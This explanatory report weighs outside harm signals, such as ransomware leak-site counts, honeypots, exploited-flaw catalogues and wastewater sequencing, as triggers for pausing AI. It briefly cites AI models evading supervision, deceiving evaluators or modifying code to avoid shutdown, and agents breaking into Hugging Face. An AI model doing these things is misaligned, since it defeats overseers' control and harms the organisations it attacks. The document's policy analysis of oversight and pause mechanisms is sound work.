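# Cyberattack surges, outbreak alerts and unusual financial flows as signals for pausing AI

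## What does it mean to pause AI on signs of harm in the world?

Pausing artificial intelligence (AI) means temporarily stopping or limiting the training of an AI model, a running AI service, or the computing power behind either. Most proposals for deciding when to pause rely on evidence from inside an AI company, such as a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, or an engineer catching a model evading supervision. Another possibility is to look for signs of harm in the rest of the world. If an AI system were helping criminals break into hospitals or helping someone grow a pathogen, the damage would leave traces in data unrelated to AI, such as counts of ransomware attacks (where intruders lock a victim's files and demand payment), emergency-department records, wastewater samples, and bank transfers. If those signs were bad enough, they might justify pausing AI, perhaps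 even before anyone had proved that AI was responsible.

### Degrees of a pause

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that the common idea of an AI "kill switch", with only on and off settings, reduces stopping to one mechanical act and hides the harder questions of who may stop what, and on what evidence.

A company that runs a model for its customers has many options between leaving it fully on and shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of measures, from suspending an account or a group of accounts to shutting the model down for everybody. In between, the company can throttle the service by capping how many answers the model may produce in an hour, disable a capability, for instance by filtering out answers about dangerous chemistry, or forbid a whole class of high-stakes uses. A filter makes sense where a single dangerous answer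 could cause the harm, while a cap suits harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation.

All of these act on a service that is already running. A pause can also apply to training, the long computation that produces a model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish restricting training from restricting inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further tuning of a finished model). They note that measures against training matter less if a dangerous system already exists. If attacks surge this week, the models behind them already exist, and a halt to training leaves them running.

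Pauses also differ in length. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any worried staff member be able to start a short halt, with increasingly senior approval required for longer ones. A pause can also end up broader than the one ordered. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access returned on 1 July.

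Every measure on a running service works only if somebody still controls the model. The provider of a hosted model has that control because each request passes through its servers, where it can log the request, refuse it or cut the customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the file of numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see that use or recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The remaining option is to control the hardware. That is feasible for large data centres, but Barnett and colleagues give the monitoring of consumer computers their lowest grade for technical readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

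### Harm signals and developer-side signals

A harm signal is a measurement of damage, or of its immediate traces, from outside the AI developer's own systems. If a country's hospitals report three times their usual number of ransomware attacks in a month, that count is a harm signal. A developer-side signal comes from inside an AI company or its cloud provider, such as a usage log or a test result. Anthropic had one when it detected a state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The company then disrupted the campaign.

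"Normally" in the hospital example refers to a baseline, the level one would expect if nothing unusual were happening, allowing for trend and season. A count of attacks means little without one. With a baseline, someone can write a trigger, a rule set in advance that ties a particular reading of a signal to a particular response. A hypothetical trigger might be, "If ransomware reports stay at twice their baseline for two weeks, providers of hosted models must throttle their coding tools." Without the advance commitment, officials are only reacting to bad news, which they do already. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to define such "triggers" for its emergency plans, but they left open what the triggers should measure.

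One reason to look for signs of harm outside AI companies is that the people who can see the danger are seldom the ones who can see the damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. It concludes that for most types of incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it. A harm signal does not depend on the developer being honest or alert. If someone misuses a model to cause an outbreak, hospitals' case counts rise whether or not the developer has noticed the misuse.

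Some harms never show up in a developer's data. One of the ten cases was a cluster of influence operations, funded by Russia's military intelligence service, that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered it, and Gomez and colleagues judge that even perfect data-sharing among AI companies would have missed it. Open-weight models are the hardest to pause, and data-sharing would presumably miss much of what people do with them too, because no provider keeps logs when people run them on their own hardware.

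A company's internal monitors appear to miss some problems even in its own service. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. This is only weak evidence about the harms at issue here, because production incidents differ from misuse.

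Harm signals also measure what people care about. A count of victims shows that attacks are happening, while a laboratory test can show only that a model might help with one. Health agencies, security firms and banks already have some of the necessary systems for other purposes. Financial firms, for instance, track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses pass a set tolerance.

### From the first damage to the pause

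Several steps lie between the first damage and a pause. Harm begins. Somebody detects it. Somebody confirms that it is real and not a quirk of the data. Investigators link it to AI, and then to a particular AI system. A government or a company decides to pause, and engineers carry the decision out. If the steps follow one another, the total delay is their sum:

total delay = detection + confirmation + link to AI + link to a system + decision + execution

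Suppose a criminal gang uses a hosted AI model to break into the networks of small clinics, and the first break-in happens on day 0.

| Step | Days it takes | Days since the harm began |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring system reports a surge in attacks | 12 | 12 |
| Analysts confirm that the surge is real | 5 | 17 |
| Investigators find that the gang is using AI | 20 | 37 |
| Investigators identify the AI system | 9 | 46 |
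| The government decides to order a pause | 3 | 49 |
| The provider carries out the order | 1 | 50 |

The first 12 days are the detection lag, the time from the start of a harm to when a monitoring system reports it. The next 34 days are the attribution lag, the time from detecting the harm to linking it to an AI system. Full attribution also requires determining whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which nobody in the example has tried to do.

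Instant action by the government and the provider would hardly help these clinics, because the pause would still come on day 46 instead of day 50. Skipping the two steps that link the attacks to AI would bring the pause forward 29 days, to day 21. If the number of victims doubles every ten days, it grows about fourfold by day 21 and 32-fold by day 50. But on day 21 nobody would know which system to pause, or whether AI was involved at all, so the order would have to cover many systems, most of which had no part in the attacks. Investigators might shorten the wait by working on several steps at once, though the wait would still last at least as long as the slowest step.

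Perez makes a similar point about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that courts have helped to take down. Even if a judge rules quickly, investigators still need time to detect the threat, work out where to intervene and obtain an order, and the harm may continue in the meantime.

Knowing that an AI system is doing harm is evidently not enough to get it stopped. Perez also studied 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, and found that nothing halted the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. Somebody had already linked each case to AI, at least by the time the database recorded it. In 506 of the 972, by his count, a stop was technically available but nobody had the legal authority to compel or perform it. Two language models did the first round of coding, and the catalogue leans heavily towards deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms,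 so the 80 percent figure should not be applied to cyberattacks or outbreaks.

The chain also shows the two main objections to relying on harm signals. The first is that a harm signal appears only after damage has begun. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that, for some incidents, the chance to intervene may have passed by the time anyone confirms the harm. The second is that attacks and illnesses surge for many reasons, and counting them does not identify the cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

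### Has anyone adopted such a trigger?

No government or AI company is known to have set a rule in advance that pauses AI when an outside measure of harm passes a threshold. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. The leading developers' own frameworks commit them to delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but none provides for halting a model that is already running.

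When harm does trigger a legal duty or power, it is generally an event that somebody has already connected to an AI system. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents works this way, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, and so would the emergency power in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Companies have also halted systems after visible harm, without needing a statistical baseline to identify which system to stop. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages, and Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

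The triggers proposed for AI mostly concern the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the basic form: if a model can give effective help with a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that help. A developer that cannot meet this condition would probably have to pause further development. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the phrase "trigger points", but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes these as moments for running another evaluation, defined by such things as training compute and user access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a warning scheme with five severity levels, meant to help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. The scheme is based mainly on how models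 behave, for instance whether they deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown.

O'Brien and colleagues come closer with an invented case. A company loosens the limit on how many requests users may send. Journalists then reveal that political forces are using agents built on the company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team, which treats journalism as a source of data, restores the limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. This is a measured pause based on outside evidence. But the journalists have already named the model, which was the step that took longest in the clinic example.

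Gomez and colleagues come closest to a real proposal. For harms that are always present across a large population, they argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, "a principle not yet incorporated into any AI framework". Their method, borrowed from finance, is to agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and then set tolerances. This differs in two ways from pausing AI on signs of harm in the world. Much of the data would come from developers, such as OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. And crossing a tolerance would make the matter reportable but would not stop a model. They also concede that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to provide reliable baselines.

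Their wider framework is also hard to use for this purpose because its first question is whether AI was a causal factor. One of the ten test cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed a role for AI, so the result was "discard". An unexplained outbreak or wave of intrusions would presumably be discarded too, until somebody linked it to AI.

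## How soon would a surge in cyberattacks show in the data?

A decoy machine can flag a new attack within seconds, but an estimate of what an attack cost takes about two months. In general, data on attempts arrive sooner than data on damage. This makes it harder to design a trigger for a pause, because the number of attempts is a poor guide to harm.

| Series | What it counts | How soon the public sees it |
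|---|---|---|
| Decoy machines | Attempted attacks on bait | Days (detection takes seconds) |
| Security firms' telemetry | Attempts that a firm's products block | Often months, in periodic reports |
| Catalogues of exploited flaws | Software flaws that attackers have used | Days to months after first use |
| Ransomware leak sites | Organisations that gangs claim to have hit | Weeks after the break-in |
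| Reports to regulators | Attacks that victims declare | Weeks, if at all |
| Loss estimates | Money lost | About two months |

Companies that sell security products publish most of these series, and they have an interest in attacks seeming to rise. The main exceptions are government agencies and a British monitoring centre that the insurance industry set up.

### Decoys and telemetry

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer put on the internet to attract attacks. It has no legitimate users, so nearly everything that reaches it is a scan or an attack. On 24 September 2026, someone tried to exploit a flaw in Citrix NetScaler Gateway, a remote-access product, on a decoy in the security firm GreyNoise's network. The flaw was not yet public. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* (2026) reports that the firm's software labelled the traffic malicious within seconds. The firm published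 this account four days later.

Decoys show attacks nearly as quickly once a flaw is public. On 8 November 2026 VulnCheck, a firm that sells information on software flaws, published a batch of flaws in the medical-records program OpenEMR and put vulnerable copies of the program online as decoys in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived the next day and that the decoys had recorded 1,053 by 27 November. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so the count mostly measures how busy a few attackers were. It also jumped partly because VulnCheck had only just put the decoys online.

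Larger networks have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Edge systems take the brunt of internet-wide exploitation attempts* (2026) reports that GreyNoise counted 2.97 billion malicious sessions between 23 July and 31 December 2025, 392 million of them from a single hosting provider. One password-guessing campaign grew from 2,000 addresses to 300,000 in 72 days. A trigger based on the number of attacking addresses would have registered a 150-fold increase, even though the uniform traffic pointed to central coordination.

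Some surges in decoy traffic come before the announcement of a new flaw. Between mid-December 2025 and late March 2026, GreyNoise identified 104 surges aimed at 18 makers of network equipment. In about half of them, the same maker announced a new flaw within three weeks. CyberScoop's *Network 'background noise' may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* gives the median warning as nine days, while GreyNoise's own press release (2026) gives 11. Within six weeks the share had reached nearly two-thirds, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), leaving more than a third of the surges without a matching announcement. Big equipment makers announce flaws often, so some of the matches would have happened by chance.

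Decoys also miss many attacks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on open data, calculates that internet-facing decoys have detected attacks on only a quarter of the flaws that catalogues list as exploited. The share is 45 percent for network devices and 2 percent for operating systems. Decoys cannot detect phone calls in which an attacker talks an employee into handing over access. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 11 percent of the intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, began with such a call, and 32 percent began with an exploited flaw.

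Security products collect data from real organisations. Express Computer's *Nation-state actors and cybercriminals shift from 'Breaking In' to 'Logging In'* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, blocks an average of 230 billion threats a day. Cloudflare could presumably see a change within hours, but outsiders learn of it when the company chooses to publish. The number is also hard to interpret, because a blocked attack did no harm and the total can grow when the company wins customers or widens its definition of a threat.

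### Catalogues of exploited flaws

Attackers never use most published software flaws. Several organisations keep catalogues of the ones they do use, and the best known is from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the competing service KEVIntel, said that CISA's list is authoritative but incomplete and leans towards the needs of US federal agencies. Each entry sets those agencies a deadline for patching, so adding one is partly a policy decision. Dewhurst also said that some software makers exaggerate the danger of their flaws and others play it down. On 4 December, almost four weeks after the attacks on the OpenEMR decoys began, CISA's catalogue still contained none of the OpenEMR flaws, while VulnCheck's had all eight that attackers had tried.

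The newest figures for the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation seem to contradict each other. Mandiant puts the mean at about minus seven days, meaning that attackers exploited flaws on average about a week before a patch existed. VulnCheck puts the median at 80 days after publication in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

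Both can be right, because a few flaws that attackers exploit in secret for months before disclosure can pull a mean below zero and hardly move a median. If attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before disclosure and four others 20 days before, on the day itself, 5 days after and 40 days after, the mean is minus seven days and the median is zero. VulnCheck's figures also include old flaws that attackers start exploiting years after publication, which raises its median.

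VulnCheck's own measures also conflict with each other. The median time got shorter, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Someone who wanted a trigger for "attackers are getting faster" would have to choose one of these measures, and only the median would have shown attackers speeding up in that period.

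Counts of exploited flaws also differ. VulnCheck found 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). Rapid7's *The Attack Cycle is Accelerating* (2026) reported a 105 percent increase for the same year, from 71 to 146. Rapid7 counted only serious, newly disclosed flaws, a much smaller group.

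### Dwell time and ransomware counts

Damage takes longer to show because victims first have to notice it. Mandiant's global median for dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before discovery, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT staff, the median was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to a subset of very long intrusions through network equipment that lacks normal monitoring, so it need not mean that ordinary criminals have become harder to spot. One hidden program stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone.

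If AI-assisted break-ins surged today, the typical criminal case might be discovered in two weeks and the typical spying case in four months. Mandiant's annual report would show the surge even later, since an intrusion from January 2025 entered its published figures more than a year afterward. The report also covers only the cases Mandiant investigated.

The most closely watched measure of damage is the number of organisations named on ransomware gangs' leak sites. The gangs name organisations they claim to have robbed to press them to pay, and security firms count the names. The third quarter of 2026 set a record in several of these tallies. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Check Point's count for that quarter, and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) gives its count for the quarter before. *Q3 2026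 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports Comparitech's figures, and *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports Nord Security's.

| Firm | Claimed victims, July to September 2026 | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nord Security | 2,894 | +8.6% |
| Check Point | 2,830 | +32% |
| Comparitech | 2,627 | +27% |

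A fourth firm, ZeroFox, logged at least 2,381, about 14 percent above its previous record, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026). The firms agree that the number rose, but a trigger set at 25 percent growth over the previous quarter would have fired on only two of the three counts in the table.

The latest monthly figure is also a record. Comparitech counted 1,122 ransomware claims in November 2026, up from 1,040 in October, and published the number on 2 December (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November*, 2026). A one-month rise can mislead, though. NCC Group's October count of 1,049 was reported as a surge (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter*, 2026), but it followed a weak September and was still below the 1,073 NCC counted in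 August (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*, 2026).

The date of a posting can differ from the date of the attack. The gang N0n tends to advertise a victim's industry and country about a week before naming it. Another gang, DeadLock, posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older cases. Black Kite, a firm that rates companies' cyber risk, found that 84 percent of postings go up on weekdays, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). This suggests that the gangs post on a working-week schedule.

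### Why the count and the harm can part ways

One widely exploited flaw can distort a year-on-year comparison. In early 2025, the gang Cl0p added about 390 names to the leak sites in one burst, after breaking into many companies through a single file-transfer product. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reports that listings fell 7.1 percent between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but rose 5.3 percent if Cl0p is left out of both periods.

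The number of victims named on leak sites can also rise because fewer victims pay. Gangs use the sites to press for payment, so a victim that pays promptly may never appear on one. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimates that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest share on record, and the negotiation firm Coveware now puts the share below 25 percent. Suppose gangs hit 1,000 organisations each quarter and name all the victims that don't pay and none that do. If the share that pays falls from 40 to 25 percent, the number of victims named rises from 600 to 750, a 25 percent increase with no change in the number of attacks.

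Ransomware gangs also exaggerate their attacks. When Comparitech published its figures, victims had confirmed only 74 of the 1,122 attacks that gangs claimed in November. The others may still be real, because many companies don't disclose attacks. BetaNews' *Q3 ransomware attacks up 36 percent year-on-year* (2025) reports an estimate by BlackFog, another security firm, that nearly 85 percent of ransomware attacks in the third quarter of 2025 went unreported. But ZeroFox expects unverified and exaggerated claims to become routine in 2027.

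A data series can also fall without a drop in crime. Brokers who sell access to hacked networks used to advertise on public forums, where their listings gave early warning of ransomware. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the listings fell from about 620 a quarter to about 370. ZeroFox thinks it very unlikely that crime fell. Police had seized two of the main forums, a third had gone down, and the brokers had moved to private channels.

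Mandatory reports to regulators avoid the boasting, but victims can report only the breaches they have discovered, so dwell time still delays the data. Intruders breached the retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) over the Easter weekend of 2025. About two weeks later, on 2 May, the UK's data protection regulator confirmed in the ICO's *Statement on cyber incidents impacting retailers* (2025) that it had received reports from M&S and the Co-op, another retailer. The regulator knew of those attacks while they were still doing damage, but a statement naming two companies provides no baseline for detecting a surge.

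A new duty to report would also raise the count even if attacks did not increase, because victims who used to keep quiet would start reporting. Similarly, the number of published software flaws has multiplied partly because the programme that assigns their ID numbers let more organisations issue them, according to Zero Day Clock. A trigger based on incident reports would need a new baseline each time the law changed.

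### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) measures how much harm an incident does, whereas a count of victims gives a dental practice the same weight as a car manufacturer. The insurance industry set up the CMC as an arm's-length body, and it rates large incidents from one to five, similar to the hurricane scale. The rating combines costs such as lost business, IT repairs and disruption to suppliers with an estimate of how many people or organisations were affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

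| | M&S and Co-op | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Easter weekend and late April 2025 | Late August 2025 |
| Rating | June 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Category | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated loss | £270m to £440m | £1.9bn (range £1.6bn to £2.1bn) |

The CMC rated the retail attacks about two months after the breach, and the rating appears in Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*. It treated the two attacks as one event because it suspected the same attackers. M&S had suspended online orders on 25 April, at a reported cost of £3.8 million a day, according to ICAEW's *What to learn from the M&S and Co-op cyber attacks* (2025).

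The intrusion at Jaguar Land Rover stopped car production for five weeks from 1 September and affected about 5,000 businesses (MCAC, *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history*, 2025). Wells (2025) gives the range of the loss. Business Today's *Jaguar Land Rover hack triggers £1.9 billion economic loss* (2025) dates the rating to 22 October, 51 days after production stopped and about two weeks after it restarted. A pause triggered by the rating would have come after the worst of the damage.

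A provisional rating could probably come sooner. Category 3 covers losses from £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), so nobody needed a precise estimate to see that weeks of halted car production would lead to losses in that range. Some of the data also arrives quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that the assessment of the retail attacks used consumer-spending data, which showed a 22 percent fall in average daily spending at M&S.

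The Jaguar Land Rover case also shows how a victim count can miss a change in severity. The attack, the costliest cyberattack in British history, came in the third quarter of 2025. Check Point counted 1,592 victims on leak sites that quarter, slightly fewer than the 1,607 of the quarter before, according to OffSeq's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). If AI helped criminals carry out fewer but more damaging attacks, leak-site counts might stay flat or fall while losses rose. A loss index would catch this, though the CMC covers only the UK and a sum in pounds is a poor measure of harm to hospital patients.

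### Has AI already raised the number of attacks?

People expect a surge because AI models have become good at finding software flaws. Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its AI flaw-finding project, and some commentators predicted a "vulnpocalypse" of mass exploitation. Ransomware claims reached a record in late 2026, and NCC Group linked the October rise to attackers using AI to find flaws and ways into networks quickly. Rebecca Moody, Comparitech's head of data research, attributed the rapid growth of N0n to AI. N0n first appeared in September and led the November ranking with 124 claims. Infosecurity Magazine's reporting of these two explanations includes no count of attacks that used AI.

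Gangs have grown that fast for other reasons. The Gentlemen went from 40 claimed victims in the last quarter of 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026. Check Point attributes this to the gang's founder, an experienced criminal who had fallen out with the gang Qilin over an unpaid commission and who started with a stockpile of about 14,700 hacked network devices. Nord Security adds that he recruited former colleagues by offering them 90 percent of each ransom, compared with the usual 70 to 80. Nord attributes the wider rise to rivalry between these two gangs, a recovery from earlier police action, and a shift from locking files to just stealing them, which lets one group hit many victims at once. This is also a security vendor's interpretation, but Nord cites specific changes in how the gangs work.

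The timing of the increases offers little support for the AI explanation. Check Point's quarterly count rose by 52 percent at the end of 2025, from 1,592 to 2,416, then fell by 12 percent. That rise was larger than the 32 percent rise in the third quarter of 2026 that people now attribute to AI, yet it happened in a period when Mandiant's investigators saw only a minor role for AI. Mandiant, which investigated intrusions throughout 2025, found attackers using AI in some of them but declined to call it the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. It attributed the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures.

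If AI were helping attackers exploit new flaws much faster, the catalogues should list more flaws exploited soon after publication. VulnCheck found about 200 exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as before, although far more flaws were being published. It also traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Attackers had exploited only one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, concludes that for now the models help defenders more than attackers.

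That conclusion has two weak points. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to register it as AI-discovered, so the 1,061 come mostly from people trying to get flaws fixed. And VulnCheck's data end in June, just before the ransomware counts rose sharply. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, had 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month, compared with about 83 a month in VulnCheck's data up to June. This comparison is rough, but it shows no jump in July and August, when Check Point counted about 2,000 ransomware victims. Flaws that attackers first used in those months may not have been listed yet.

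The rise in claimed victims is well supported. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number rose 50 percent in Nord Security's count, 61 percent in Comparitech's and 78 percent in Check Point's. AI may account for some of the increase, especially since September. But these series track victims, flaws and traffic, not whether attackers used AI, so even a much steeper rise would not show what caused it.

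## How soon would biosurveillance detect a deliberate or engineered outbreak?

Biosurveillance means watching a population for signs of disease. Doctors may recognise a strange disease from a handful of patients, but if a new virus looked like an ordinary winter infection, current systems would probably miss it until thousands or tens of thousands of people had caught it. Delay matters even more with outbreaks than with cyberattacks, because an infection keeps spreading with no further effort from whoever started it.

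| System | What it measures | Can it reveal an unknown pathogen? | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndromic surveillance | Symptoms recorded at emergency departments | Only as an unexplained rise in symptoms | Waiting for enough people to fall ill |
| Laboratory diagnosis | Samples from patients | Yes, if someone sequences the sample | Waiting for a doctor to suspect something |
| Wastewater testing | Listed pathogens in sewage | No | Sampling schedule and laboratory work |
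| Metagenomic sequencing | All genetic material in sewage or swabs | Yes | Waiting for enough infections, then laboratory work |
| Outdoor air sampling | Listed pathogens on air filters | No | Collecting and testing the filters |

### Patients and laboratories

Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms, such as fever with a cough, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Software compares each day's count with a baseline for the place and season. Most US emergency departments send their records to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), usually within a day of the visit, so most of the delay comes before reporting. People have to fall ill, feel bad enough to go to hospital, and do so in numbers that stand out from the baseline.

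Suppose the emergency departments of a city of 10 million see 1,000 patients with fever and cough on a normal day, and officials investigate if the number reaches 1,150. Suppose also that infections double every three days and that 5 percent of infected people go to an emergency department, five days after catching the virus. The extra 150 patients then mean that 3,000 people caught the virus on a single day, five days earlier. By the time the count reaches 1,150, about 46,000 people in total have caught it, nearly 0.5 percent of the city.

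An unusual illness can be detected much sooner. The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia late that month, and the city's health commission announced it on 31 December. Scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January. Even with alert doctors, that was about a month after the first known illness.

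Hospital laboratories mostly test for pathogens on a list. If every test comes back negative, someone has to decide to sequence the sample, which may not happen if the illness is mild. Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023) proposed a network called Threat Net that would routinely sequence samples from emergency-department patients, so that finding a new pathogen would not depend on a doctor suspecting one.

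### Wastewater tests for known pathogens

Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewers, often before they see a doctor and sometimes without ever seeing one. Laboratories usually look for it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. The CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System covers more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*.

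Two measles outbreaks show how much warning sewage testing can give. In August 2025, sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Neither patient knew they had been exposed. In Oregon, nobody was testing the sewage for measles at the time of a 30-case outbreak, but researchers later found the virus in stored samples from about 10 weeks before the first reported cases. The lead time would probably be shorter elsewhere, because the Oregon outbreak hit a close-knit community that seldom sought medical care.

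PCR can miss even a well-known virus. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026) summarises a CDC report on two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. Wastewater testing detected one before doctors reported it but missed the other, which was caused by a strain that accounted for about 5 to 10 percent of US measles cases in 2025. Officials later released a modified test that detects the strain better. A new pathogen is harder to detect, because no PCR test for it exists until someone has found and sequenced it.

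### Sequencing everything in the sample

Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require a list of organisms to look for. A machine reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software works out which organisms the fragments, or "reads", came from. Detecting human viruses in sewage this way is difficult because they contribute very little of the genetic material. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues analysed 481 samples from four studies. Only about 2.5 to 18 of every million reads came from viruses that infect humans, depending on the study.

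The authors worked at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US project that its parent organisation, SecureBio, has since renamed SecureBio Detection. They wanted to know how many people must catch a virus before sequencing finds it. For each virus and study, they estimated the virus's share of all reads when 1 percent of the population catches it in a week. The share rises and falls roughly in proportion to the number of new infections, so

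expected reads from the virus = total reads × the virus's share of reads

When 1 percent of people are infected each week, the share of sequencing reads that come from SARS-CoV-2 ranges across studies from 3.8 in 10 billion to 2.4 in 10 million. A billion reads would therefore contain about 240 from the virus at the high end of that range and probably none at the low end. Grimm and colleagues counted a virus as detected after 100 reads and calculated what it would cost to sequence deeply enough to reach that threshold at a single site for a year.

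| Type of virus and method | To detect it by the time 1% have caught it | To detect it by the time 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus-like, all genetic material | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, all genetic material | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2-like, enriched for listed viruses | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

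Norovirus is cheap to find in sewage because it infects the gut and people shed a lot of it there. Enrichment uses probes to pull out the genetic material of about 40 listed respiratory viruses before sequencing. This makes those viruses much cheaper to find, but Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make it harder to find unexpected viruses, which are the main reason to sequence everything.

The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ and because data are sparse. Influenza was so rare in the unenriched samples that the data gave only an upper limit on its share. The group later estimated that three of the largest commercial sequencing runs every week would typically flag a virus that sheds like influenza A only when about 2 percent of the people in the monitored areas had caught it, or 200,000 people in a city of 10 million. It also estimated that about $10 million a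 year could pay for a system, using sewage and nasal swabs, that finds a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it, though it stressed how uncertain this estimate was.

The data are improving quickly. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a sequencing network that SecureBio helps to run. Between December 2023 and December 2025, CASPER collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states and sequenced each to a depth of about a billion read pairs. Its results followed the same trends as PCR and clinical data for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and another common respiratory virus. But the sites cover 13 million people, less than 4 percent of the US population.

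In its March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that CASPER had detected measles 21 times, once from what appeared to be a single case among more than a million people. The group cautions that it has not counted the measles cases CASPER missed. Measles is also easier to detect than a new virus, because software can match even a few reads to a known genome. Reads from an unknown virus may match nothing, and analysts then have to decide whether the reads matter.

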